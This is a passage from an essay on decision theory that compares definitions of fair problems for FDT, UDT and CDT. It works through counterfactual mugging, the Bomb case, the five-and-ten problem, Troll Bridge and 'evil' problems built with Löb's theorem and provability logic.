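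Yudkowsky and Soares's later definition requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". The draft that Schwarz refereed for a journal specified "actual and counterfactual behavior". Yudkowsky and Soares use mechanical blackmail to show how well FDT does, so they evidently count the whole arrangement as one problem, including the part in which no letter arrives. By the same reasoning, counterfactual mugging is fair if the problem includes both outcomes of the coin toss, but if the problem begins only once the coin has landed heads, what the agent would have done on tails belongs to a different problem.

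Arbital's definition, the broadest, allows payoffs to depend on an agent's "choices and policies" but not directly on its algorithm. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a payer called "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to any agent that would refuse to hand over the $100 in Nesov's case. No-mega asks for nothing and offers the agent no choice. Its payment depends only on the agent's policy, so it fits Arbital's definition. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude it because it pays for behaviour in a different problem.

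| Case | Yudkowsky's earlier definition | Yudkowsky and Soares | Arbital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | fair | fair | fair |
| Transparent boxes | not fair | fair | fair |
| Mechanical blackmail | not fair | fair | fair |
| Counterfactual mugging | not fair | fair if the problem includes both sides of the coin | fair |
| No-mega | not fair | not fair | fair |
| Payment only to alphabetisers | not fair | not fair | not fair |

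Arbital's definition is too broad for comparing decision theories by their earnings. If No-mega and Nesov's payer both base their payments on the agent's answer to the same request, each rewards the answer the other doesn't, so no theory can do best with both. The definition from Yudkowsky and Soares avoids this, but it is unclear whenever the boundary of the problem is unclear. The same commenter put No-mega and Nesov's payer in one box, from which No-mega emerges with probability p and Nesov's payer otherwise. An agent that knows this faces a single problem in which both payments depend on its behaviour. Paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy if p is below about 33%.

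### The agent who already has the letter

Schwarz considers FDT's verdicts on blackmail and transparent boxes insane. In his blackmail case, you can avoid ruin by paying the blackmailer $1, and you are certain never to be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. Anyone who already has the blackmail letter does far better by following CDT, and anyone who already sees the million in the transparent box does $1,000 better.

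FDT's advice to refuse looks worse when the blackmailer demands only $1, but FDT also gives that advice in fewer cases. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses only when the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, so it would pay almost any real blackmailer. Schwarz allows for this by stipulating that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, and the objection then applies in full to the few refusers who get a letter.

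Schwarz also has a more technical complaint, about what FDT evaluates. When an FDT agent considers refusing, it imagines a world in which no letter arrives and so it never refuses anything. But if an agent were to refuse, it would refuse, so FDT can't be evaluating the act of refusing. Schwarz recommends that FDT's defenders talk only about the output of the procedure. His criticism is sound as far as the wording goes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT agents imagine impossible worlds, but they point out that CDT agents do too, as in XOR blackmail.

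One of Schwarz's readers objected that if predictors never err, the situations in which FDT agents do worse can't occur. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often earn more on average across a population, but he prefers to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better.

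MacAskill judges acts and agents separately, so he can accept that it may be right to be a person who refuses blackmailers and still right to pay once a letter arrives. Demski wants the two judgements to agree, and holds that the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should in turn prescribe the best acts.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill devised a case in which following the best policy kills the agent. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent, predicted that it would take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb there. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note with her prediction and the bomb's location. The agent is the last person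 in the universe, so its choice can't influence anyone else.

The case resembles mechanical blackmail, with $100 as the demand and the bomb as a threat that appears only if the predictor expects the agent to pay. An agent who takes Right always loses $100. An agent who takes Left loses no money, but burns to death in the one case in a trillion trillion when the predictor is wrong. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill says that FDT therefore recommends Left, even though the agent can see the bomb.

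He thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most. CDT and EDT both satisfy the principle here and recommend taking Right.

Demski compares the agent to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, lost, and now complains that the bet was foolish. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and should judge them by how they do in that whole process. Across that process, the agent that takes Left almost always saves $100 and almost never sees a bomb. If there were no predictor and the agent simply chose between a bomb and a $100 charge, FDT would also recommend Right.

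The comparison has a weakness, since a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right. Anyone who replies in terms of policies has to explain why the agent shouldn't. MacAskill makes a similar point about parents who hope that their daughter will follow the theory that earns the most. They would hope that she took one box if they didn't know what was in Newcomb's opaque box, but both boxes if they did. Similarly, parents who could see the bomb would surely want their daughter to take Right.

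Another commenter on the essay asked what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left, and the real agent finds a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. The best policy in that case is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is, so UDT gives the intuitive answer. The objection works only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. An agent that sees the bomb then can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it cares only about itself, it may take Right, reasoning that a simulation will end whatever it chooses, while a real person who takes Left will burn.

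UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its agents value whole histories of the world without singling out one person in them as "me". The commenter thought this was acceptable for an AI but a problem for people, who may well have such values. Someone replied that, before opening their eyes, even a selfish person would want to commit to taking Left. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that the person in the story has made no such commitment. The commenter did not know how to show that the person should act as if they had.

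### After the coin has landed tails

In the blackmail and Bomb cases, defenders of policies can say that agents who follow the best policy hardly ever end up in trouble. That reply doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, because half of the agents who would hand over the $100 see tails and lose it, even if the payer's predictions are never wrong. The agent knows that the coin has landed, that it made no promise, and that nothing it does will get it the $10,000. Those who think it should refuse accept that it would have missed $10,000 on heads, but they consider this irrelevant.

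Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* mostly replied that an agent should want to be the kind that pays, and that the only way to be that kind is to pay when asked. One of them imagined the payer explaining, on heads, that it would have handed over $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent would then wish it were the paying kind. But on tails it has reason to wish it were the refusing kind, so its wishes don't settle whether it should pay unless one side of the coin has priority. The reply is harder to accept when the stakes are higher. In one commenter's version, the payer asks the agent on tails to murder 15 people, and on heads it would have explained how to build a safe AI.

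As in Newcomb's problem, even a CDT agent has a reason to pay if it may be a simulation run by the payer and cares about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, its answer could earn the real agent $10,000, so at even odds of being the simulation, the expected value of paying is again $4,950. A reader made much the same argument about blackmail, and Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself.

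A symmetric version of the case removes the losing side. Whichever way the coin lands, the payer asks for $100 and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid on the other side too. An agent that pays on both sides gains $9,900 for certain, while an agent that considers only the side it is on refuses and gets nothing. This persuasive example may prove less than it seems to, because an agent that knows it would treat the two sides alike can regard its answer on this side as settling its answer on the other, and so expect to be paid on this side. If the payer asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, the two decisions are no longer the same, and the agent can't simply assume that one answer settles both.

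Those who accept the argument for paying still have to say what point of view the agent should judge its policies from. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed out that an agent judging from before it knew which payers existed has to allow for No-mega, so whether it should pay depends on how likely each payer seemed. But paying only loses money if the agent judges from after it has met Nesov's payer and learned that the coin landed tails. Others replied that the agent should do what its past self would have committed to for exactly this situation, and that meeting Nesov's payer is no reason to suspect that No-mega is watching too. That answer requires a past self that didn't yet know the result. If the payer had used a fact that the agent knew from the start, such as whether the first digit of pi is odd, even a UDT agent would have no earlier point of view from which paying looked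 like a good bet.

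## Why proofs about one's own choice can mislead

A deterministic program can return only one output for a given input. As with the program for dividing $10, any statement about what would follow if it chose differently has a false premise and is trivially true. The same difficulty arises with probabilities. To calculate how likely a payoff is given an act, an EDT agent divides the probability that both occur by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it won't perform the act, this means dividing zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*.

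The proof-searching agent described earlier was safe from false promises, because acting on one would show that it was false. But a false warning can prevent the action that would disprove it. If an agent proves that leaving the money would earn it nothing, it doesn't leave the money, so nothing ever contradicts the warning.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can spoil a trivial choice. An agent may take $5 or $10, and it cares only about money. It can read its own code and the code of its universe, which run roughly like this:

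```
universe:
    if the agent takes ten, return 10
    if the agent takes five, return 5

agent:
    search for a long time for proofs of statements like
        "if I take five, the universe returns x, and
         if I take ten, the universe returns y"
    if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take five
    otherwise, take ten
```

A proof of the statement W, "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing", would favour the $5, though one would expect the agent to find no such proof and so to take the $10.

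1. Suppose that W has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof.
2. According to W, the $5 is worth 5 and the $10 is worth 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, which makes the first half of W true.
4. The agent hasn't taken the $10, so the second half of W has a false premise and is true as well.
5. Therefore, if W has a proof, W is true.

The agent can go through these steps itself. The conclusion still depends on the supposition that a proof exists, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that W does have a proof. The agent therefore finds it and takes the $5.

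Every statement the agent has proved is true, so checking the proof would reveal no mistake. Thinking for longer doesn't help either. An agent with plenty of time takes the $5, while one with too little time to find a proof would take the $10 by default.

People can have equally absurd beliefs about what they won't do. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might think, "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind." Demski and Garrabrant note that this does no harm, because the person still concludes that taking the $5 would be bad. The program's absurd belief does harm because it is about the better option.

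An agent that relies on others to find proofs is also at risk. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and then takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give it a proof that favours a bad action, and the agent's check won't catch this because the proof is valid.

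### What Löb's theorem says

Löb showed that arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only about statements that it can also prove outright, even though it seems obvious that whatever has a proof is true. In the five-and-ten problem, steps 1 to 5 prove "if W has a proof, then W is true", so W itself must have a proof.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out a famous special case of Löb's theorem. Because 0 = 1 is false, the statement "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the claim that arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove this statement only if it can also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system of arithmetic therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

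The same theorem can also help programs earn more. Levine describes FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. If the statement "both cooperate" has a proof, each finds that proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so they cooperate. Unlike the clique program in the $10 game, FairBot doesn't need its opponent to have identical code.

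Recent formal work has focused on this helpful use. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked such cooperation proofs in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies a similar program that looks only for proofs up to a length k, and uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how large k must be for a standard proof system, and Levine lists the general question as an open problem. An answer might also indicate how long an agent in the five-and-ten problem can search before finding its misleading proof.

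Both cases involve the same circular reasoning, but the FairBots go on to do what their proof describes. Half of W concerns an act that the agent never performs, and is true only because the agent never performs it.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to block such proofs, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* makes it the agent's first instruction. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it won't take some action. If there is, it takes that action at once. Nesov and Slepnev call this playing chicken with the universe.

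With this rule, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would cause the agent to take it, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists. W can't be proved either. The universe's code implies that taking the $10 pays $10, but according to W it pays nothing. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so a proof of W would lead to a proof that the agent won't take it, which can't exist.

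An agent can get the same protection from the order in which it searches. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies an agent that tries out the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose that the possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10 and that the agent resolves ties in favour of the $10. Benson-Tilsen's theorem then gives these results:

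| First payoff tried for taking the $10 | First payoff tried for taking the $5 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | the $10 |
| $0 | $5 or $10 | the $5 |
| $5 or $10 | any | the $10 |

The agent goes wrong only if it starts with the worst payoff for the better action and a higher one for the other. In general, an agent of this kind is sure to choose the best action only if it tries the highest possible payoff first for every action. With that order, if it could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that the action led to the highest payoff, and so it would have a reason to take it. This is why it matters that the agent Soares and Fallenstein used in the $10 game searched from the best outcome down.

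Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule as Slepnev states it also requires an oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a statement has a proof, which no computer can do.

### Two attempts at a general definition

The rule protects one kind of agent, but it doesn't define what would have happened if a given program had returned something else. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) look for a definition that would cover any program.

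The first attempt at a definition uses one of Pearl's diagrams and changes the output of the agent's algorithm, as an FDT agent does. This depends on having the right diagram, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Such a method would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it.

Opponents that only partly match the agent are harder still to handle. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copies its choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the diagram includes the link between their choices, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Without the link, defecting looks better by 1. Soares and Fallenstein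 also have no rule for how a change should spread to algorithms that correlate with the agent's but don't refer to it.

Their second attempt replaces the diagram with the best-to-worst proof search from the $10 game. The proof locates the agent in its environment, so no separate step is needed for that. This works when the program under study is the proof search itself, for the reason Benson-Tilsen gives.

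The search fails for other programs. Suppose that returning High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1, and that a program always returns Low. The search starts with the best outcome, 3, and we assume it checks Med before High. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". The search therefore reports Med as the best action, although High pays more.

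Because of this failure, a payer can't rely on proofs to work out what another program would have earned by choosing differently, even though an agent may be able to use them to compare its own options. The search also needs a proof that an action leads to a definite outcome, so it doesn't handle chance well.

### Exploring at random

Real agents are never quite certain what they will do, since a computer can malfunction. This uncertainty avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and would probably do harmful things. The agent therefore expects bad results from going right, however pleasant the path itself is. In a similar case from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that learned it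 was taking the best action would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

One remedy is to have the agent occasionally choose an action at random. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem many times will then sometimes take the $10 and see that it gets $10. The agent mustn't be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat what it learned as applying only to exploration.

But exploration shows what happens when an agent acts out of character, which may differ from what happens when it regularly acts that way. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's character, or even their source code, but may not foresee a random theft. A random theft might therefore be profitable, while a habit of stealing would keep the applicant from getting the job.

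The payment case shows how much this can cost. Suppose an agent meets the payer in many rounds under rule B and does the opposite of its usual choice in 1% of them. The payer forecasts the usual choice but can't foresee the exceptions.

| Usual choice | What the agent gets in a usual round | What it gets when it explores |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $1,000 | $1,000 | leaves it and gets $0 |
| Leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | takes it and gets $1,001,000 |

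Either way, the agent's experience suggests that taking the money earns $1,000 more. An agent that started out leaving the money would learn through exploration to take it, as CDT recommends, and its usual payment would fall from $1,000,000 to $1,000. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested the related method of reasoning as if each program had a small chance of being replaced by a random one. The reply was that the agent's copies would all have to randomise together, which isn't realistic when the copies are separate players.

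### Troll Bridge

The rules that block misleading proofs can also create them. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents results by Sam Eisenstat as a story. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the first version, the troll blows it up only if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, so the bridge is safe, assuming arithmetic is consistent.

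The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. It would do so only if it had also proved that crossing leads to 0 or 10.
3. Arithmetic would then have proved two different payoffs for something the agent does, so it would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and the payoff would be −10.
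5. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent wades through the stream. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, because the agent reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the wading itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own arithmetic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

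A commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, arguing that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove about itself. Demski agrees that the fault isn't obvious but compares the agent to a chess player who thinks, "I'd have to be mad to make this move, so I'd play the rest of the game badly." The player's reasoning may be circular, because the only reason to avoid the move may be that it looks mad, and it looks mad only because the player avoids it.

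The mistake is clearer in the second version, where the agent weighs probabilities and plays chicken by taking any action to which it assigns zero probability. The troll blows up the bridge only if this rule made the agent cross. A similar argument convinces the agent that crossing leads to an explosion. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in the explosion, crossing would be worth the risk as long as the chance of safety was above about one in ten million. The agent still refuses because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses.

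Random exploration doesn't help either if the troll counts it as a dumb reason to cross. According to Demski, an agent that combines learning with logical reasoning may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning can avoid this if it starts by expecting the bridge to be safe. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that a troll who punishes exploration stops only learners that began with low expectations of crossing.

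The troll is unfair in the later versions, where the payoff depends on why the agent crosses. In the first version, the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses and on a fact about arithmetic, so any two agents that cross get the same payoff. That makes the problem fair, and the agent still gives up 10 points.

Another possible repair is to trust the shortest proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would quickly find proofs that taking $5 pays 5 and taking $10 pays 10. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the misleading proof could be shorter if someone rewrote the universe as a more complicated program with the same results. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a similar idea with an early form of Troll Bridge, in which one action pays $10 if arithmetic is consistent and $0 if it isn't, and the alternative pays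 $5.

Demski describes the result as a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule can be misled by the proofs in the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common, and an agent with the rule can fail at Troll Bridge. Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard a test. That seems reasonable for the agent that relies only on proofs, but less so for the agent that could have weighed the risk.

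### Changing the source code

Another proposal grades agents on their counterfactuals. The agent forecasts the payoff of every action, and the set-up usually carries out the action with the highest forecast but occasionally picks one at random. An agent does well if it earns a lot and its forecast for the action carried out is accurate. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that forecast a payoff of $0 for taking the $10 would take the $5. Its forecast for the $5 would be accurate, but it would earn less than it could.

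The hard case is an agent that can tell when a random action is coming. It does fairly well if it ignores this information, but if it uses it, some actions again have zero probability and the agent needs another way to forecast their payoffs. The proposal therefore provides a way to test theories of counterfactuals but doesn't supply such a theory.

Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* tries to avoid impossible suppositions. The first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While an agent is still deciding, it doesn't know its choice and can usefully reason about what follows from each option. Once it has chosen, every statement about what would have followed from the option it rejected is trivially true. Taylor's main complaint is that one agent then has difficulty judging another's choice, because the two know different things. A payer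 judging an agent's choice would have the same problem.

Taylor prefers the second alternative, in which the source code varies with the policy. Suppose a robot learns that its code is A and then does X. Later it wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. Code A always leads to X, so a robot that did Y would have had different code, say B, and would never have seen that its code was A. The robot can imagine this without contradiction. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that code A takes the $5 no longer implies anything about taking the $10, because an agent that took the $10 would be running other code.

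Imagining that the robot had code B also means imagining a different past, in which its programmers wrote B. A separate copy made from the same code would then presumably have had code B too, so if the payer had studied such a copy, the payer's forecast would have been different. This is an advantage over Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should suppose only that it is a different kind of agent.

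But the robot has to decide what the world would be like if its programmers had written B. A commenter described an agent that repeatedly chooses between left, which pays 10, and right, which pays 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it imagines a world in which its programmers built an agent that goes right despite all that experience. Such a world might be strange in other ways, and going right might pay 100 there. The agent would then go right in the real world and get 5.

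Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect maximiser choosing the worse option, as a logical counterfactual requires. That may be true, but whether a supposition leads to good choices matters more than how strange it is, and the commenter's example suggests that Taylor's may not. Taylor acknowledges that the theory is unfinished and that it is harder to analyse because what an agent sees now can depend on what it would do later.

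*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn about one another, formalises a similar idea. If an agent considers an action that it has zero probability of taking, it infers that it is in a universe other than the real one. The action's value then depends on the agent's beliefs about such universes, so the commenter's worry seems to apply here too. Sjölander instead proposes a causal approach in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual payoff, which requires no proofs about the agent's code.

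### A payer that knows what the agent expects to do

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) gives a reason to doubt that any method of choosing will always work. He divides an agent into Emma, who forms beliefs using only the laws of probability, and Dan, who makes the choices. To avoid dividing by zero, he assumes that Emma gives every option some chance of being Dan's choice.

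Hoang's first theorem states that there are problems with n options in which Emma must think it at least 1 − 1/n likely that Dan will choose badly. The proof uses n closed boxes and a payer that Emma believes knows her beliefs:

1. The payer looks for boxes that Emma thinks Dan will choose with a probability of 1/n or less. There must be at least one, because n probabilities that were all above 1/n would add up to more than 1.
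2. It puts a prize in the first such box and leaves the others empty.
3. Emma knows this rule and her own beliefs, so she can work out where the prize is.
4. She thinks Dan has at most a 1/n chance of choosing that box, so she expects him to miss the prize with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n.

With ten boxes, Emma thinks Dan is at least 90% likely to choose an empty one. He can't solve this by reliably following her advice, because if she expected him to, she would think him likely to choose the box she recommended, and the payer would have put the prize in a different one.

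Hoang concludes that some decisions choose the option with the best expected payoff, but that no algorithm can guarantee doing so. The proof is sound, but the payer in it considers more than the agent's choice. Two agents that choose the same box can receive different amounts because they had different beliefs about what they would choose. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some algorithm could guarantee the best expected payoff with every payer that looks only at choices.

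Hoang also applies the division to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payer fills the opaque box with a probability equal to its estimate of how likely the agent is to take one box. If the payer has no information that Emma lacks, she can calculate its estimate herself, and learning Dan's choice wouldn't change her answer, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If the payer knows almost everything about Dan, Emma learns a great deal about the payer's estimate from his choice, and taking one box is better.

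## A formal test of fairness and its limits

No algorithm can always do best, even when payers look only at an agent's choices. Hoang's theorem left this case open. The proof requires an exact definition of such a payer, which the informal accounts of fairness don't give.

### The test in symbols

Suppose that an agent must press one of two buttons, left or right, and receives either $1,000 or $1,000,000. Let a stand for the agent's choice, written as a pair of statements, "the agent presses left" and "the agent presses right", exactly one of which is true. Let P stand for the payment rule. P(a) is then another pair, "the agent gets $1,000,000" and "the agent gets $1,000", and again exactly one is true. If b is a second agent's choice, the rule is extensional, or fair, when this formula holds for every a and b:

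```
(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))
```

The double arrow means "if and only if". Between two pairs of statements, it means that the first statements in each pair are both true or both false, and so are the second statements. So a ↔ b is true when the agents press the same button, and P(a) ↔ P(b) is true when they get the same amount. The single arrow means "if ... then". The whole formula means that if two agents press the same button, they get the same amount. It doesn't restrict what they get if they press different buttons.

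So far this is ordinary logic. Provability logic adds one symbol, the box, which is useful here because agents and payers may act on what they can prove about each other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, □A means that A is provable in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The logic is called GL, after Gödel and Löb, and its characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem in symbols:

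```
□(□A → A) → □A
```

A problem is provably fair if GL proves the fairness formula for it. This is easy to check when the agent's choice appears only outside the provability operator (□) in the payment rule, as it does when Newcomb's payer simply runs the agent. In that case, two agents that make the same choice must receive the same payment.

### Fair but not provably fair

A payer that forecasts by proof can fail the test. Suppose the payer gives an agent $1,000,000 if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the agent will press left, and $1,000 otherwise. One agent always presses left. Another has an oracle that can tell whether PA is consistent, and presses left only if it is. PA is consistent, so both press left. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the second agent will press left, and that agent gets only $1,000. The payer meant to reward the agent's choice, but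 the payment also depends on whether PA can prove what that choice will be.

Other rules do treat all agents alike, although GL can't prove it. In a variant of the five-and-ten problem, taking the $5 always pays $5. Taking the $10 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. PA proves only truths, so it never proves this about an agent that does take the $10. Every agent that takes the $10 therefore gets $10, and the problem is fair.

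To see why it isn't provably fair, compare an agent that always takes the $10 with one that takes it only if PA is consistent. PA can't rule out that it is consistent and yet proves itself inconsistent. In that case both agents would take the $10, but PA would prove that the second one wouldn't, so the first would get $10 and the second nothing. This possibility is false, but because PA can't rule it out, PA can't prove that the two agents always get the same amount.

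### Building an evil problem

A forum user called drnickbone argued that every decision theory does badly on some fair problem on which a simple rival does well. Such problems are known as evil problems. In a version with the two buttons, the payer picks a decision theory T and computes what T would do in this same problem. It pays $1,000 to agents that do what T would do and $1,000,000 to agents that do otherwise.

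This looks circular, because T's choice depends on the problem and the problem mentions T's choice. The construction gets round the circle in four steps:

1. Write a payment rule F(a, b) with two blanks, the first for the agent's choice and the second for the choice to avoid. It pays $1,000 if they match and $1,000,000 if they don't.
2. Find out what T would do if its own choice went into both blanks. Call the answer B. A result called the fixed point theorem guarantees that B exists, provided that T takes account of the problem only through what is provable about it. Any two answers are provably equivalent, so it doesn't matter which one we use.
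3. Put B into the second blank for good. The payment rule is now P(a) = F(a, B).
4. Let a follower of T choose. Its choice is B, which matches, so it gets $1,000.

Suppose that B turns out to be "left":

| Agent | Presses | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of T | left | $1,000 |
| Program that always presses left | left | $1,000 |
| Program that always presses right | right | $1,000,000 |
| Agent that works out B and does the opposite | right | $1,000,000 |

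The rule provably passes the formal test. The agent's choice appears only outside boxes, and B is the same whichever agent is choosing, so replacing an agent's procedure with another that makes the same choice never changes the amount. Yet an agent that follows T always gets the lower amount.

This happens to modal UDT, a version of UDT written in provability logic that uses the best-to-worst proof search from the $10 game. If the payer targets this agent, the agent can prove that its choice will match B and that it will therefore get $1,000 whichever button it presses. Since the payoffs are tied, it presses the first button. It correctly predicts its payoff but gets $999,000 less than a program that always presses the right-hand button.

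Yudkowsky's Gloria, defined as an agent that always makes the best-paid choice in a decision-determined problem, seems to escape a payer who pays less for whichever button the agent would press. If the payer found that Gloria would press left, left would pay less, and pressing it would contradict Gloria's definition. The same is true of right. But the payer can compute what any real program does, so no program can behave as Gloria does in every decision-determined problem. Nobody can build Gloria for this reason, though it remains a standard for judging programs.

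### Versions with boxes

One of drnickbone's examples is closer to Newcomb's problem. The payer simulates a follower of timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT from Yudkowsky's earlier paper, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. A real follower of the theory reasons that its choice must match the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. Any other agent that doesn't follow timeless decision theory could do the same, because the payer never examines the agent who is actually choosing. If the transparent box held $999,000 instead of $1,000, the CDT agent would get nearly twice as much as the follower of timeless decision theory.

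Choosing at random doesn't protect the target. In another of drnickbone's examples, there are ten boxes, and the payer puts $1,000,000 in the one that a follower of the theory is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. The follower does best by picking each box with 10% probability. The prize then goes in box 1, and the follower wins $100,000 on average. Any other agent that can work this out takes box 1 and gets the million. Unlike Hoang's payer, this one puts the money in the same box for everyone.

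Skalse (2021) makes the same point with smaller sums in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque one, but not both. The opaque box is empty if the targeted theory permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise.

| What the theory permits | Opaque box | A follower gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
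| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | empty | nothing | $1,000 |
| Either box | empty | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 |

In the last row, a follower may do as well as the rival, but only by luck or by a rule outside the theory.

Causal decision theorists can't dismiss this case as they dismiss Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, Joyce's Rachel could say that Irene's options were better than her own. But as Skalse points out, each box here holds the same sum for everyone, and each act has the same effects whoever performs it. The payer also only has to compute what the theory recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to follow the theory, and doesn't have to predict anyone's choice.

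### The copy of the FDT agent

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss such a case in a footnote. They imagine having a copy of Fiona, their example of an FDT agent, and punishing anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, might win.

This is awkward for their informal definition of fairness, because the copy game meets it. They call the game intuitively unfair to Fiona all the same, and suggest comparing Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" games with Carl's in "act differently from Carl" games. With the sums from the button problem, and assuming that each agent can work out what the other's copy does, the results are:

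| Agent | Payer has a copy of Fiona | Payer has a copy of Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Carl | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each column of the table has a different winner. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest instead comparing each agent's result in the game aimed at that agent. Both agents get $1,000, so neither comes out ahead.

The suggestion is reasonable for this game, where we only have to replace one name with another. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know of no principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, and that they don't know whether a match always exists. Until someone finds a method, their claim to know of no intuitively fair problem on which FDT loses depends partly on their own sense of which losses to discount.

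### What stronger axioms can do

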